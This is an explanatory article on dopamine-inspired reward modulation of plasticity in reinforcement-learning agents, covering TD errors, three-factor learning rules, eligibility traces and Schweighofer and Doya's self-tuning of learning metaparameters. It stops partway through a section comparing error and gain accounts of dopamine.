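# Dopamine-style reward modulation of plasticity in reinforcement-learning agents

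## What does dopamine do for learning, and how can an artificial agent copy it?

Dopamine-style reward modulation is a family of learning methods for artificial neural networks, modelled on the brain's dopamine system. These methods send a single number to many connections at once to control how they change. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that certain neurons release widely in the brain and that changes how other neurons respond and learn. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), lists serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine as the other main neuromodulators. The cells that make these chemicals sit in a few small areas, mostly in the brain stem, but their fibres reach the cerebral cortex and much of the rest of the brain. This wiring suits a signal that many regions can use at the same time, such as how well things have just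 gone, but it is too coarse to carry instructions to individual cells.

In an artificial network, the broadcast number is the modulator signal, M. It affects plasticity, the process by which activity changes connection strengths (weights). Since about 2000, researchers have built agents with such a signal, drawing on the mathematics of reinforcement learning and the physiology of connections between neurons.

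### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze. It picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. The agent is not told which action is right, and the reward may come long after the choice that earned it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) illustrates this difficulty with a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze but reaches the dead end only many steps later, when it is hard to tell which choice was the mistake.

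The usual remedy is to learn the value V of each state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(t) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E stands for the expected amount, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the present value. A low γ makes an agent favor immediate rewards. Raising γ very close to 1 gives distant rewards more weight but slows learning, because the predictions become harder. OIST's rule of thumb is to choose γ so that 1/(1 − γ) = n when the goal is about n steps away.

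An agent that had to wait for all its future rewards before it could correct a prediction would learn very slowly. It need not wait, because correct values satisfy a condition from one step to the next: V(t) must equal, on average, r(t) + γV(t+1). The amount by which the agent's estimates miss this condition is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The agent then moves its estimate for the state it has just left a fraction α of the way towards the better figure:

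V(t) ← V(t) + α δ(t)

The fraction α is the learning rate. A value near 1 makes the latest experience override the earlier ones, and a value of 1/N averages over roughly the last N experiences.

Suppose a light comes on and juice arrives one step later, with a reward of 1. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let all values start at zero. On the first trial, the light step gives no error, while the juice step gives an error of δ = 1, so the juice step's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the light step gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 because it now leads to something of value, and the error at the juice step shrinks to 0.5. After many trials, the juice step has a value of 1, the light step has a value of 0.9, and neither produces an error. Nothing predicts the light, however, so the moment before it keeps a value of zero, and the light's arrival still produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81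 every time. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at that step is 0 − 1 = −1.

Values still have to become choices. Always taking the action with the highest estimate would stop the agent from finding out whether another is better, so many agents use the softmax rule. It gives action a the probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the estimated value of taking that action, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choice follows value. For two actions worth 1 and 0.5, the better one has a probability of 62 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 10. Programmers usually raise β as learning goes on, so that exploration gives way to use of what the agent has learned. The learning rate, the inverse temperature and the discount factor are metaparameters: settings that govern learning itself. Many agents also divide the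 work between a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions, and use the same TD error to correct both.

### The firing of dopamine neurons

Sutton and Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning in the 1980s, partly from data on animal conditioning. In the 1990s, researchers were surprised to find that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys largely matched the TD error.

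In one task described by Schultz and colleagues, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light appeared. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice reward. Some days later, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired their burst at the light instead. The reward itself no longer changed their firing. When the monkey made an error and got no juice, their firing fell well below its resting rate at the time the juice would normally have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no event in between to trigger it, so it must have depended on an internal estimate of time. The burst at the reward, the burst at the light and the drop correspond to the 1, the 0.81 and the −1 in the small case above. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the cells showed these responses. Puffs of air to the hand and drops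 of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts.

When experimenters delivered a fully predicted drop of juice half a second early or late, dopamine neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Schultz and colleagues also ran the equations on a simulated trial with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the prediction error moved from the reward to the first cue, and leaving out one reward made the error dip sharply below zero.

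This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the dopamine signal causes learning. A later experiment tested whether it does, using an effect psychologists call blocking. If a rat already expects food after a light, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. In TD terms, the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to drive learning about the sound. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Steinberg and colleagues supplied the missing error by optically activating rats' dopamine neurons at the critical time, and the rats then did learn about the added cue. The resemblance between dopamine signals and TD errors has since become one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, although researchers still dispute what else dopamine encodes.

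Because δ can be negative but a firing rate cannot, Schultz and colleagues assumed that the neurons' output equals δ plus a baseline rate. This assumption leads to a distinction between tonic and phasic dopamine. Tonic dopamine is the sustained background level, which comes from irregular firing at about four or five spikes per second. Phasic dopamine is a brief departure from that level, usually a rise of less than a second after a burst of spikes. *Homeostatic mechanisms in dopamine synthesis and release* uses a mathematical model to explain why a burst raises the concentration. At 5 spikes per second, the tissue clears the dopamine from each spike before the next one comes, but at 15 per second, clearance falls behind and dopamine builds up.

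The phasic part resembles the TD error. *To Do or Not to Do* describes a proposal by Niv and colleagues that the tonic part follows the average rate of reward over time. *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values* reports a similar pattern in 19 neurons, whose firing outside bursts rose gradually as the value of the reward rose. The two parts interact, since the effect of a burst depends on how many receptors the background dopamine already occupies. Most artificial agents copy the phasic part and leave out or subtract the baseline.

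### Why joint activity is not enough

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron, the presynaptic or sending neuron, acts on another, the postsynaptic or receiving neuron. In a model its strength is a weight, w. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together, and a Hebbian rule is any rule that changes a weight according to this joint activity. The simplest one is

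Δw = η x y

with x for the activity of the sender, y for that of the receiver and η for the learning rate. If either neuron is silent, the weight stays as it is.

Many artificial networks pass graded numbers from unit to unit. In a spiking neural network the units communicate by brief all-or-nothing pulses in time. A typical spiking neuron adds up its incoming pulses in a voltage that leaks away, fires when the voltage crosses a threshold, and then resets. Because spikes have exact times, a Hebbian rule for them can take account of order, and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) does so. With Δt for the time of the receiver's spike minus that of the sender's, a common form of STDP is

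Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

When the sender fires just before the receiver, it may have helped make the receiver fire, and the synapse grows stronger (potentiation). When the receiver fires first, the synapse grows weaker (depression). The constants A₊ and A₋ set the largest changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the change shrinks as the interval between firings grows. If τ₊ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61 per cent of the largest change and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives 5 per cent. Experimenters have found this pattern in many kinds of synapse, but by no means all.

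Neither formula contains a term for success. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate this with an animal at the junction of a T-shaped maze. Hippocampal cells that represent "at the junction" are active together with striatal cells that represent "turn left". A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between them whether the food is in the left arm or the right. This makes the next left turn more likely, even if the food is on the right, and that turn strengthens the connection again. If every joint activation changes the weights, new and trivial events also soon overwrite old memories.

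### The third factor and the eligibility trace

The repair is to make the weight change depend on a third quantity, M, that carries information about the outcome. But a pair of spikes is over within milliseconds, and the food may be seconds away. Something at the synapse has to outlast the spikes. Theorists call it an eligibility trace: a decaying record at each connection of its recent activity, which a later modulator signal can turn into a weight change. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, compare it to a flag that joint activity raises at the synapse. While the flag is up the weight can change, but without M it does not. Writing e for the trace, the general three-factor rule is

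Δw = η × M × e

The three factors are the sending neuron's activity, the receiving neuron's activity, and the modulator signal, M. The first two together produce the trace, e. Each connection has its own e, but all connections receive the same M. The trace makes learning selective because M changes only the synapses whose two neurons have recently been active together. Some of those synapses will have had nothing to do with the reward, but over many trials only the useful ones coincide with it consistently.

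In theory, the trace should last about 0.2 to 2 seconds for learning simple actions. Gerstner and colleagues illustrate why with a baby who reaches for a bottle three times, about a second per attempt, and gets hold of it on the third. If the trace fades in much less than a second, nothing remains for the reward to act on. If it lasts much longer, the reward reinforces the two failed attempts almost as much as the successful one.

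The TD update has the same form. When a value is a weighted sum of inputs xᵢ, each weight changes by α × δ × xᵢ, so δ replaces M and the input's activity replaces e. The critic's trace depends only on the sending neuron, while an actor's trace depends on both neurons because it has to credit a particular action in a particular state.

*Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) lists slow convergence among the limits of three-factor rules. Learning is slow because one number for the whole network contains very little information about how any single weight should change.

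### A test in brain slices

For decades, the eligibility trace was a theoretical assumption. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, looked for one in slices of mouse hippocampus. They made a neuron fire and stimulated its input fibres 20 milliseconds later, repeating this 100 times at five-second intervals. This order should weaken a synapse, and the response fell to 61 per cent of its starting size in one set of cells and 74 per cent in another. With the same pairing protocol, when they washed dopamine over the slice for 10 to 12 minutes, starting within a minute of the last pairing, the response rose to 169 per cent of its starting size.

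In control experiments, dopamine without any pairing left the response roughly unchanged, at 110 per cent, so dopamine alone does not strengthen these synapses. Drugs that block dopamine receptors brought the depression back (63 per cent). Pausing the stimulation of the fibres while dopamine was present did the same (61 per cent), so the synapse had to be in use for dopamine to affect it. Dopamine that came 10 minutes after the pairing only cancelled the depression, and after 30 minutes it had no effect. The groups were small, mostly six to twelve cells, but the differences were large.

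Dopamine that arrives after the spikes can therefore determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. This result does not fit the simple product η × M × e. If the spike order had left a negative trace, extra dopamine should have deepened the depression, but it reversed the depression instead. Gerstner and colleagues propose that the pairing produces a visible depression and also sets an invisible flag, which dopamine then converts into potentiation. They add that ten minutes of dopamine is not a phasic signal, and that a process on the scale of minutes may be more relevant to long-term memory storage than to learning from reward.

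Two other experiments in their review give better evidence about the time scale of action learning. Yagishita and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres in the striatum for about 0.3 seconds. Synapses grew if the stimulation came during the pairing or up to a second after it, but not if it came four seconds after. In the cortex, He and colleagues found two separate traces. Noradrenaline turned one into potentiation at delays of up to 5 seconds, and serotonin turned the other into depression at delays of up to 2.5 seconds.

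### Gate, gain and signed signal

"Dopamine modulates plasticity" can mean several things, each of which requires different code. As a gate, the dopamine signal M switches plasticity on or off. As a gain, it sets how large a change is. As a signed teaching signal, it also sets the direction. Frémaux and Gerstner found no single role in the physiological evidence. At synapses from cortex to striatum, blocking dopamine receptors abolishes spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which looks like a gate, but the experimenters tested too few concentrations to rule out a graded effect. In a summary of older experiments on these synapses, high dopamine caused potentiation, low dopamine caused depression, and intermediate levels caused no change, which is closer to a signed signal.

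The three jobs can be compared on a single weight. Let w = 0.50, η = 0.1 and e = 0.4, and let the dopamine level d have a baseline of 1, rising to 1.5 when an outcome is better than expected and falling to 0.5 when it is worse. The gate opens only when d is above baseline, the gain multiplies the update by d, and the signed signal multiplies it by the difference from baseline, d − 1. For the better outcome, the weight change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.04 with the gate, 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 with the gain, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02 with the signed signal.

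| Outcome | Gate (M = 1 if d > 1, otherwise 0) | Gain (M = d) | Signed signal (M = d − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected, d = 1.5 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| As expected, d = 1 | no change | 0.50 → 0.54 | no change |
| Worse than expected, d = 0.5 | no change | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.48 |

The bottom row shows why the choice matters. After a disappointing outcome, the gate leaves the weight unchanged, the signed signal reduces it, and the gain still strengthens the connection that led to the disappointment, only more slowly. With a pure gain, the trace alone sets the direction of the change, so the rule is still Hebbian, with a variable speed. If the trace is negative (e = −0.4), every change in the table reverses sign, so a bad outcome strengthens the synapse under the signed signal.

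Recent designs differ in how reward affects the update. The learning circuit in *Design and Development of a Neuromorphic Silicon Suite* (2026), a set of brain-inspired chip components, uses reward as a gate. Reward allows the STDP update if the eligibility trace is above zero, and the size of the update does not depend on how far the trace has decayed. A separate switch, not controlled by reward, reverses the update's sign. *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (2026) uses a signed signal, M, in a spiking network that classifies inputs. In the simplest version, M is +1 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one, so an error reverses the update. A graded version takes the spike count of the correct output neuron, subtracts that of the most active incorrect one, and divides by the number of time steps. With 12 spikes against 7 in 20 steps, M is 0.25; if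 the counts are swapped, it is −0.25.

A graded, signed signal M does all three jobs at once, since a value of zero blocks the change, the size of M scales it and the sign of M sets its direction. The TD error, δ, is such a signal. A pure gain is closer to a metaparameter, since multiplying every update by 1.5 is the same as raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.15. An agent can have both, with δ directing the changes while slower signals adjust the learning rate, the inverse temperature and the discount factor. In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that different neuromodulators play these roles in the brain.

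## How did Schweighofer and Doya let an agent tune its own learning settings?

Doya had already sketched this division of labour three years earlier. Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, a short conference abstract, proposed that dopamine carries the TD error δ and that three other neuromodulators each control one metaparameter: serotonin the discount factor γ, noradrenaline the inverse temperature β, and acetylcholine the learning rate α. A metaparameter applies to the whole learning system, so a chemical that reaches most of the brain is a plausible carrier for it. A wrong value harms learning in either direction:

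| Metaparameter | Proposed neuromodulator | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α | Acetylcholine | Learning is slow | Estimates oscillate and old experience is lost |
| Inverse temperature β | Noradrenaline | Choices stay close to random | The agent settles on an action before it has tried the others |
| Discount factor γ | Serotonin | The agent ignores delayed rewards | Predictions become unreliable and slow to learn |

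Later experiments only partly support the mapping. The evidence OIST collects is strongest for serotonin. Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, a small region of the brain stem, fire more while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories found that activating these neurons with light promotes waiting for delayed rewards. But these neurons also seem to help animals switch choices when the better option changes, and a 2021 model by Grossman and colleagues links serotonin to the learning rate. For noradrenaline, researchers have associated brief bursts with exploitation and sustained firing with exploration. Acetylcholine may not be the only other neuromodulator that adjusts the learning rate. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, a study with 102 participants, builds on a growing literature suggesting that dopamine and noradrenaline also help adjust it.

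Imaging work also complicates the idea of a single, brain-wide γ. *Efficient reinforcement learning* (Kawato and Samejima, 2007) describes imaging results that show maps of different discount factors in the medial prefrontal and insular cortex, as if the brain used several time horizons at once. An artificial agent can still use the scheme, because it needs only one broadcast number for each metaparameter.

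### Why fixed schedules fail

Doya complained that human experts had to find good metaparameters by trial and error for each task. He argued that this was why most learning robots worked only in the laboratory, while even very primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without a supervisor.

Schweighofer and Doya (2003), in *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual shortcuts of shrinking α as 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, and steadily raising β. Both rely on the world staying the same. With α = 1/t, an estimate is the plain average of all the agent's experience. If an action gives a reward of 1 on each of its first 1,000 trials and then gives nothing, the estimate takes another 1,000 trials to fall to 0.5, whereas a constant α of 0.1 gets it below 0.5 in seven. β is also high by the time the rewards stop, so the agent rarely tries other actions.

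The discount factor is harder to schedule because its best value depends on the task and the agent. Schweighofer and Doya give several reasons for not setting it close to 1. Discounting by γ is equivalent to not discounting but having a probability 1 − γ of dying at every step, so γ = 0.99 suits an agent with an expected life of about 100 steps. An animal has to find food before it starves, and a robot has to recharge before its battery runs out. In a random or changing environment, long-range predictions are unreliable. Values also become harder to learn as γ approaches 1.

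Earlier methods for automatic tuning each handled one metaparameter. Schweighofer and Arbib adjusted the learning rate separately for every synapse in 1998, and Thrun trained an extra network in 1992 to estimate how useful exploration would be. *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning* (Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto, 2002) describes an agent that adjusts β in mazes that change over time. The agent keeps a statistical model of the maze, including barriers it can detect only by bumping into them. Its estimated probability that a barrier is present drifts back towards 0.5 if it has not checked recently. If eight observations have all found the barrier, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. Once forgetting has reduced the weight of those eight observations to that of two, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The agent then sets the randomness of its choices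 from the variation in its results and from signs that the maze has changed.

This worked in the mazes, but it requires a model of the environment and does not tune α or γ. Schweighofer and Doya objected that such methods are specific to one metaparameter and often need a lot of computation and memory.

### The algorithm

Their alternative treats a metaparameter as the output of a neuron that learns by trial and error. The idea comes from the stochastic real-valued (SRV) units that Gullapalli introduced in 1990. An SRV unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a small random perturbation. If the reward increases, the unit changes its weights so that its output moves in the direction of the perturbation. For example, if a unit's unperturbed output is 2.0 and it produces 2.1 before the reward rises, its unperturbed output for the same input will then be slightly above 2.0. In the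 2003 algorithm, the unit represents a neuromodulator neuron, and its output is a metaparameter for the whole agent.

To judge whether reward has increased, the agent keeps a medium-term running average of reward, R₁, and a long-term one, R₂. Khamassi and Tzafestas (2016), in *Active exploration in parameterized reinforcement learning*, who later adapted the algorithm, give equations equivalent to these:

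ΔR₁ = (r − R₁)/τ₁

ΔR₂ = (R₁ − R₂)/τ₂

Here r is the latest reward, and the time constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how many steps each average covers. The second average takes the first as its input, so it lags behind.

Each metaparameter has a base value, b. The agent uses a perturbed version of it,

m = b + σ

where σ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of ν. The agent keeps the same σ for n steps, because a new discount factor or learning rate takes time to affect the reward. During those steps it acts and learns by the ordinary TD rules with the perturbed setting, and the base value changes by

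Δb = μ (R₁ − R₂) σ

where μ is the learning rate for the metaparameter. The agent then draws a new σ and continues. If reward has been better than usual during a positive perturbation, b rises. If it has been worse than usual, b falls. With a negative perturbation, both directions reverse.

This rule has the same form as the three-factor rule, with the reward comparison as the modulator signal M and the perturbation in place of the eligibility trace. However, it changes a setting of the learning process, while the TD error continues to change the weights.

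In this illustrative update, the agent computes β as exp(b + σ) to keep it positive. With b = 1, the base value of β is 2.72, and a perturbation of σ = 0.2 raises it to 3.32. The other settings are τ₁ = 10, τ₂ = 100 and μ = 0.5, and both averages start at 0.50. When a reward of 1 arrives, R₁ rises by (1 − 0.50)/10 to 0.55, and R₂ stays at 0.50 for the moment. The change in b is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.005, which raises the base value of β from 2.72 to 2.73. Without the reward, R₁ would have dropped to 0.45 and b would have fallen by 0.005.

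A single step like this gives almost no evidence about whether 3.32 is a better value, since the reward may have been luck, so the rule relies on averaging. Suppose that near the present setting each unit of perturbation changes the reward comparison by g, so that R₁ − R₂ = gσ + chance. Multiplying by σ and averaging gives a mean change of μgν, because chance is as likely to coincide with a positive perturbation as with a negative one. On average, the metaparameter therefore moves in the direction that increases reward, without the agent calculating g. The agent can tune α, β and γ at the same time because each has its own independent noise. For any one of them, the effects of the other two count as chance and cancel out in the long run, though they slow the search.

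The long-term average reduces this noise. Without it, the update in the example would have been 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.055, eleven times as large, and almost all of it would have reflected the usual level of reward, which is unrelated to the perturbation. Subtracting R₂ also makes the algorithm respond to changes in reward rather than its absolute level. If the reward in the example stayed at 1, the difference between the averages would peak at about 0.39 after 25 steps and shrink to 0.03 after 300. The updates therefore shrink toward zero when an agent has done well for a long time.

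### Phasic and tonic dopamine

The algorithm needs two global quantities, one for recent reward and one for reward over the long run. Schweighofer and Doya suggested that dopamine firing could encode both, with its fast (phasic) component reflecting recent reward and its slow (tonic) component reflecting the long-run reward used for comparison.

The tonic half of this idea agrees with Niv and colleagues' proposal about the average rate of reward. The phasic half is less straightforward, because a burst resembles the TD error, δ, at a single moment, while R₁ covers many steps. Averaging δ over time makes the two more comparable. Over a long enough stretch, V(t) and V(t+1) have the same mean, so the mean of δ is the mean reward minus (1 − γ) times the mean value. If the agent has learned to expect a steady reward of r₀ per step, its values are about r₀/(1 − γ), so the subtracted term is about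 r₀. A cell that smoothed dopamine bursts over many trials would thus hold roughly the difference between recent and expected reward, which the update requires. This makes the suggestion workable, but it isn't evidence that any cell does the smoothing.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that animals track reward on two time scales. Kawato and Samejima describe monkeys whose choices fit a model that combines a quickly fading memory of recent rewards with a much longer one. But in that model, the two memories determine what the options are worth, not how fast the monkey learns or how randomly it chooses.

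### Tests in static and changing tasks

Schweighofer and Doya first simulated a Markov decision task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They took the task from an experiment that Tanaka and colleagues had run on people. At each step, participants saw one of four pictures and pressed one of two buttons. One button led to a gain and the other to a loss. Their choice also determined the next picture, so accepting a loss could increase later gains.

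The best choice in such a task depends on the discount factor, γ. In a simpler example with invented amounts, one option gives a reward of 1 now and 1 at the next step, while the other gives a loss of 1 now and a reward of 5 at the next step. The first is worth 1 + γ and the second −1 + 5γ, so the agent should accept the loss only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.3, it prefers the immediate gain by 1.3 to 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it prefers the delayed one by 3.5 to 1.9. Further learning about the values would not change the choice of the agent with γ = 0.3.

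The second test was a non-linear control task, in which the effect of an action is not simply proportional to its size. Schweighofer and Doya report that the algorithm robustly found suitable metaparameter values and adjusted them over time, in both static and changing environments. These tests are narrow. The decision task has four pictures and two buttons, which give only eight combinations of state and action, so an experimenter could find good settings by brute force. The task can show that the rule finds good values, but not that it would still work in a large problem, where each perturbation might take thousands of steps to affect the reward.

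Khamassi and Tzafestas describe in more detail what happens when the task changes. A simulated robot had to keep a person's attention, which the simulation scored from 0 to 10. The robot chose one of six actions and picked a number between −100 and 100 that specified how to carry it out. Only one action worked at any time, and only with a number close to a hidden target. Two metaparameters controlled exploration: β for the choice of action, and the width of the random spread around the number.

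With fixed settings, the robot had to give up either precision or flexibility. A spread of 20 let it find a new target, but its choices were so scattered that attention stayed below 7.5. A spread of 10 let attention reach 10, but the robot never found the new target after it moved from −20 to 20 and the correct action changed. Khamassi and Tzafestas let the difference between the two reward averages control both metaparameters. When reward fell below its long-term average, β dropped and the spread widened until the robot had found the new target. In a harder version, the correct action and the target (−50 or 50) alternated every 1,000 steps. Over ten simulations each, the best fixed setting levelled off at about 6, while the self-tuning robot adapted more slowly at first but then reached 10. A third robot, which explored according to its statistical uncertainty, adapted fastest at first but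 then got worse because it gradually averaged the two conditions.

Their version leaves out the noise, which simplifies the problem. The designers already knew that the agent should explore more when reward drops. Nobody can say in advance whether a drop in reward calls for a higher or a lower discount factor, so an agent tuning that setting needs the noise to find out. The results therefore support comparing two reward averages, but not using noise to search for better settings.

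Two other models do use the noise. *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines* applies nearly the same rule to the amount of exploration noise. This amount varies randomly around a mean, and the mean moves towards the current value when a reward signal is positive. In a simple task where the target switched from +1 to −1 during learning, the system reached the right answer faster than with a fixed noise level. *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process* uses a product of noise and reward to model how people adjust the speed and retention of their own motor learning. The model predicts that people will learn faster if the experimenter pays them for learning more, and slower if paid for learning less, even though nobody tells them the payment rule.

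Recent rewards also help when metaparameters are tuned by gradient descent. In *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), agents recovered faster after each task switch when the function that set their metaparameters received recent rewards as input.

### Who tunes the tuner?

Schweighofer and Doya acknowledge that their algorithm removes three numbers that an expert had to set but introduces new ones. They count five additional parameters: the time constants τ₁ and τ₂, which the whole agent shares, and μ, ν and n, which belong to each neuromodulator neuron. If each of the three metaparameters has its own μ, ν and n, the total is eleven. Schweighofer and Doya ask whether the agent would then need "meta-meta-learning", and so on without end.

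Replacing the old settings with new ones is worthwhile only if the new ones need less careful tuning. Schweighofer and Doya describe their method as robust and generic. Some tolerance is to be expected, because a poor μ or ν mostly makes the search slower or more erratic, whereas a poor γ can make the best behaviour impossible to learn, as in the example above. If one set of values for the five parameters works in many tasks, an expert has to find it only once.

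In *Metaplasticity as a Neural Substrate for Adaptive Learning and Choice under Uncertainty*, Farashahi, Donahue and colleagues (2017) doubt that an algorithm like Schweighofer and Doya's can find the right learning rate in a changing task, because the time constants of the reward averages would themselves have to fit how uncertain and changeable the environment is. They simulated a simple learner that chooses between two options, one with an 80 per cent chance of reward and the other with 20 per cent, which swap places after a fixed number of trials. The best learning rate was moderate when the options swapped every 80 trials and higher when they swapped every 20. When the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, with a swap every 80 trials, a lower rate was best because single outcomes were less informative.

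The equations show why frequent swaps cause trouble. A perturbation has to last long enough to affect R₁, and R₂ has to change more slowly still, or it absorbs the effect it should reveal. The whole process also has to be fast compared with changes in the environment if the metaparameter is to follow them. A period of 1,000 steps, as in the robot task, gives ample time for this, but twenty trials give very little. Each swap also makes reward fall, whatever the learning rate, so a good perturbation that coincides with a swap counts as a bad one.

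The noise does not depend on when the swaps happen, so that last error is random and should cancel out over many blocks. The algorithm could therefore find one good compromise value for a task that always changes at the same pace. But the algorithm is probably too slow to raise the learning rate just after each swap and then lower it. Farashahi and colleagues built a model in which the synapses themselves make that adjustment.

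In nature, the regress ends with evolution, which selects the learning machinery along with the body. Doya and others also used evolution to tune artificial agents. Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and mutates successful candidates, to find metaparameters for simulated foraging. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2011), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, evolved the metaparameters and reward functions together with the policy by which an agent selects among its basic behaviours. The agents learned those behaviours by reinforcement learning within their lifetimes.

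The set-up needed only a few robots because each one hosted a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. According to Elfwing's *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), the doctoral thesis this work came from, an agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent in another robot, and its chance of having offspring depended on its "health" at that moment. No program ranked the agents. Each metaparameter was a gene with a real-number value, but if a metaparameter was to change during an agent's life, the constants in its formula were the genes instead.

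Evolution produced agents that never explored at random and always took the action with the highest estimated value. Elfwing links this to the evolved rewards, which guided the agents towards useful states and so reduced the need for exploration. The best value of one metaparameter thus depended on the rest of the agent's design, which is hard for an expert to foresee when setting β by hand. But a gene keeps its value for life, so if the environment changes in a way that the evolved formula does not cover, the population needs generations to adjust, while an agent with Schweighofer and Doya's rule can begin to adjust within its lifetime.

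## Should the dopamine-like signal carry the error or set the learning rate?

In Doya's mapping, dopamine carries the TD error and acetylcholine sets the learning rate. Some neuroscientists now argue that dopamine itself sets the learning rate, at least in animals that are new to a task. Someone building an agent has to decide whether the modulator signal M should determine the direction of a weight change or only its size.

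On the error account, dopamine (D) is the signed error δ, and something else supplies the learning rate α:

Δw = α × D × e, where D = δ

On the gain account, another part of the brain computes an error ε, and dopamine sets how much of it the synapse takes in:

Δw = D × ε × e, where D is never negative

Dopamine could also carry the finished product, α × δ. If the learning rate never changes, a recording of dopamine cannot separate the product from the error alone, because the two differ only by a constant. Three other observations can separate the accounts:

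| Observation | Dopamine is the error | Dopamine is the gain | Dopamine is the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dopamine when an outcome is exactly as expected | New learning | No learning | New learning |
| Extra dopamine when an outcome is worse than expected | Smaller or reversed downward change | Larger downward change | Smaller or reversed downward change |
| Faster learning from an error of the same size | Dopamine stays the same | Dopamine rises | Dopamine rises |

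The middle row gives the sharpest contrast. With an error of −0.2, a trace of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the normal weight change is −0.02. If dopamine is the error and a laser adds 0.5 to it, the change becomes 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03, which encourages the behaviour. If dopamine is the gain and the laser doubles it, the change becomes −0.04, which discourages the behaviour more strongly than normal.

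### Speed against noise

A changing learning rate is useful because any constant one is a compromise. Suppose an agent updates its estimate V by α(r − V) and the average reward suddenly shifts. Each trial leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap, so (1 − α)ⁿ of it remains after n trials. The agent needs 22 trials to close at least 90 per cent of the gap with α = 0.1, but only 4 with α = 0.5.

The faster agent pays for this when nothing is changing. Its estimate is a weighted sum of past rewards, with weights α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. If the rewards are independent, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the reward times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to

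α / (2 − α)

With a fixed learning rate α and independent rewards, the long-run variance of the reward estimate is α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. This ratio is about 0.05 for α = 0.1 and 0.33 for α = 0.5. If an option pays 1 on 80 per cent of trials and 0 otherwise, the estimate typically differs from 0.8 by 0.09 when α = 0.1 and by 0.23 when α = 0.5.

An agent could learn both quickly and precisely if it raised its learning rate α for only a few trials after a real change, but it would have to distinguish a change from bad luck. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) builds on a theory by Yu and Dayan that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the ordinary variability of outcomes in a known situation, and unexpected uncertainty is the extra uncertainty that appears when the situation itself changes. For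 example, a model of London's temperature in each season allows for warm and cold days, but a change in the climate will produce readings outside the range it allows for. Expected uncertainty should lower the learning rate, since a single outcome is weak evidence, and unexpected uncertainty should raise it. Yu and Dayan proposed that acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty.

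A single surprising outcome could come from a real change or from noise, so the agent has to look at several outcomes in a row. Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, point out that real changes make consecutive outcomes more alike, whereas noise makes them less alike.

### The case for the error

The causal evidence for the error account starts with the blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which artificial dopamine bursts restored learning even though the rats already expected the reward. If dopamine only set the learning rate, the bursts should not have had this effect, because there was no error to multiply. Small prediction errors always remain, but if they average zero, amplifying them doesn't change that average.

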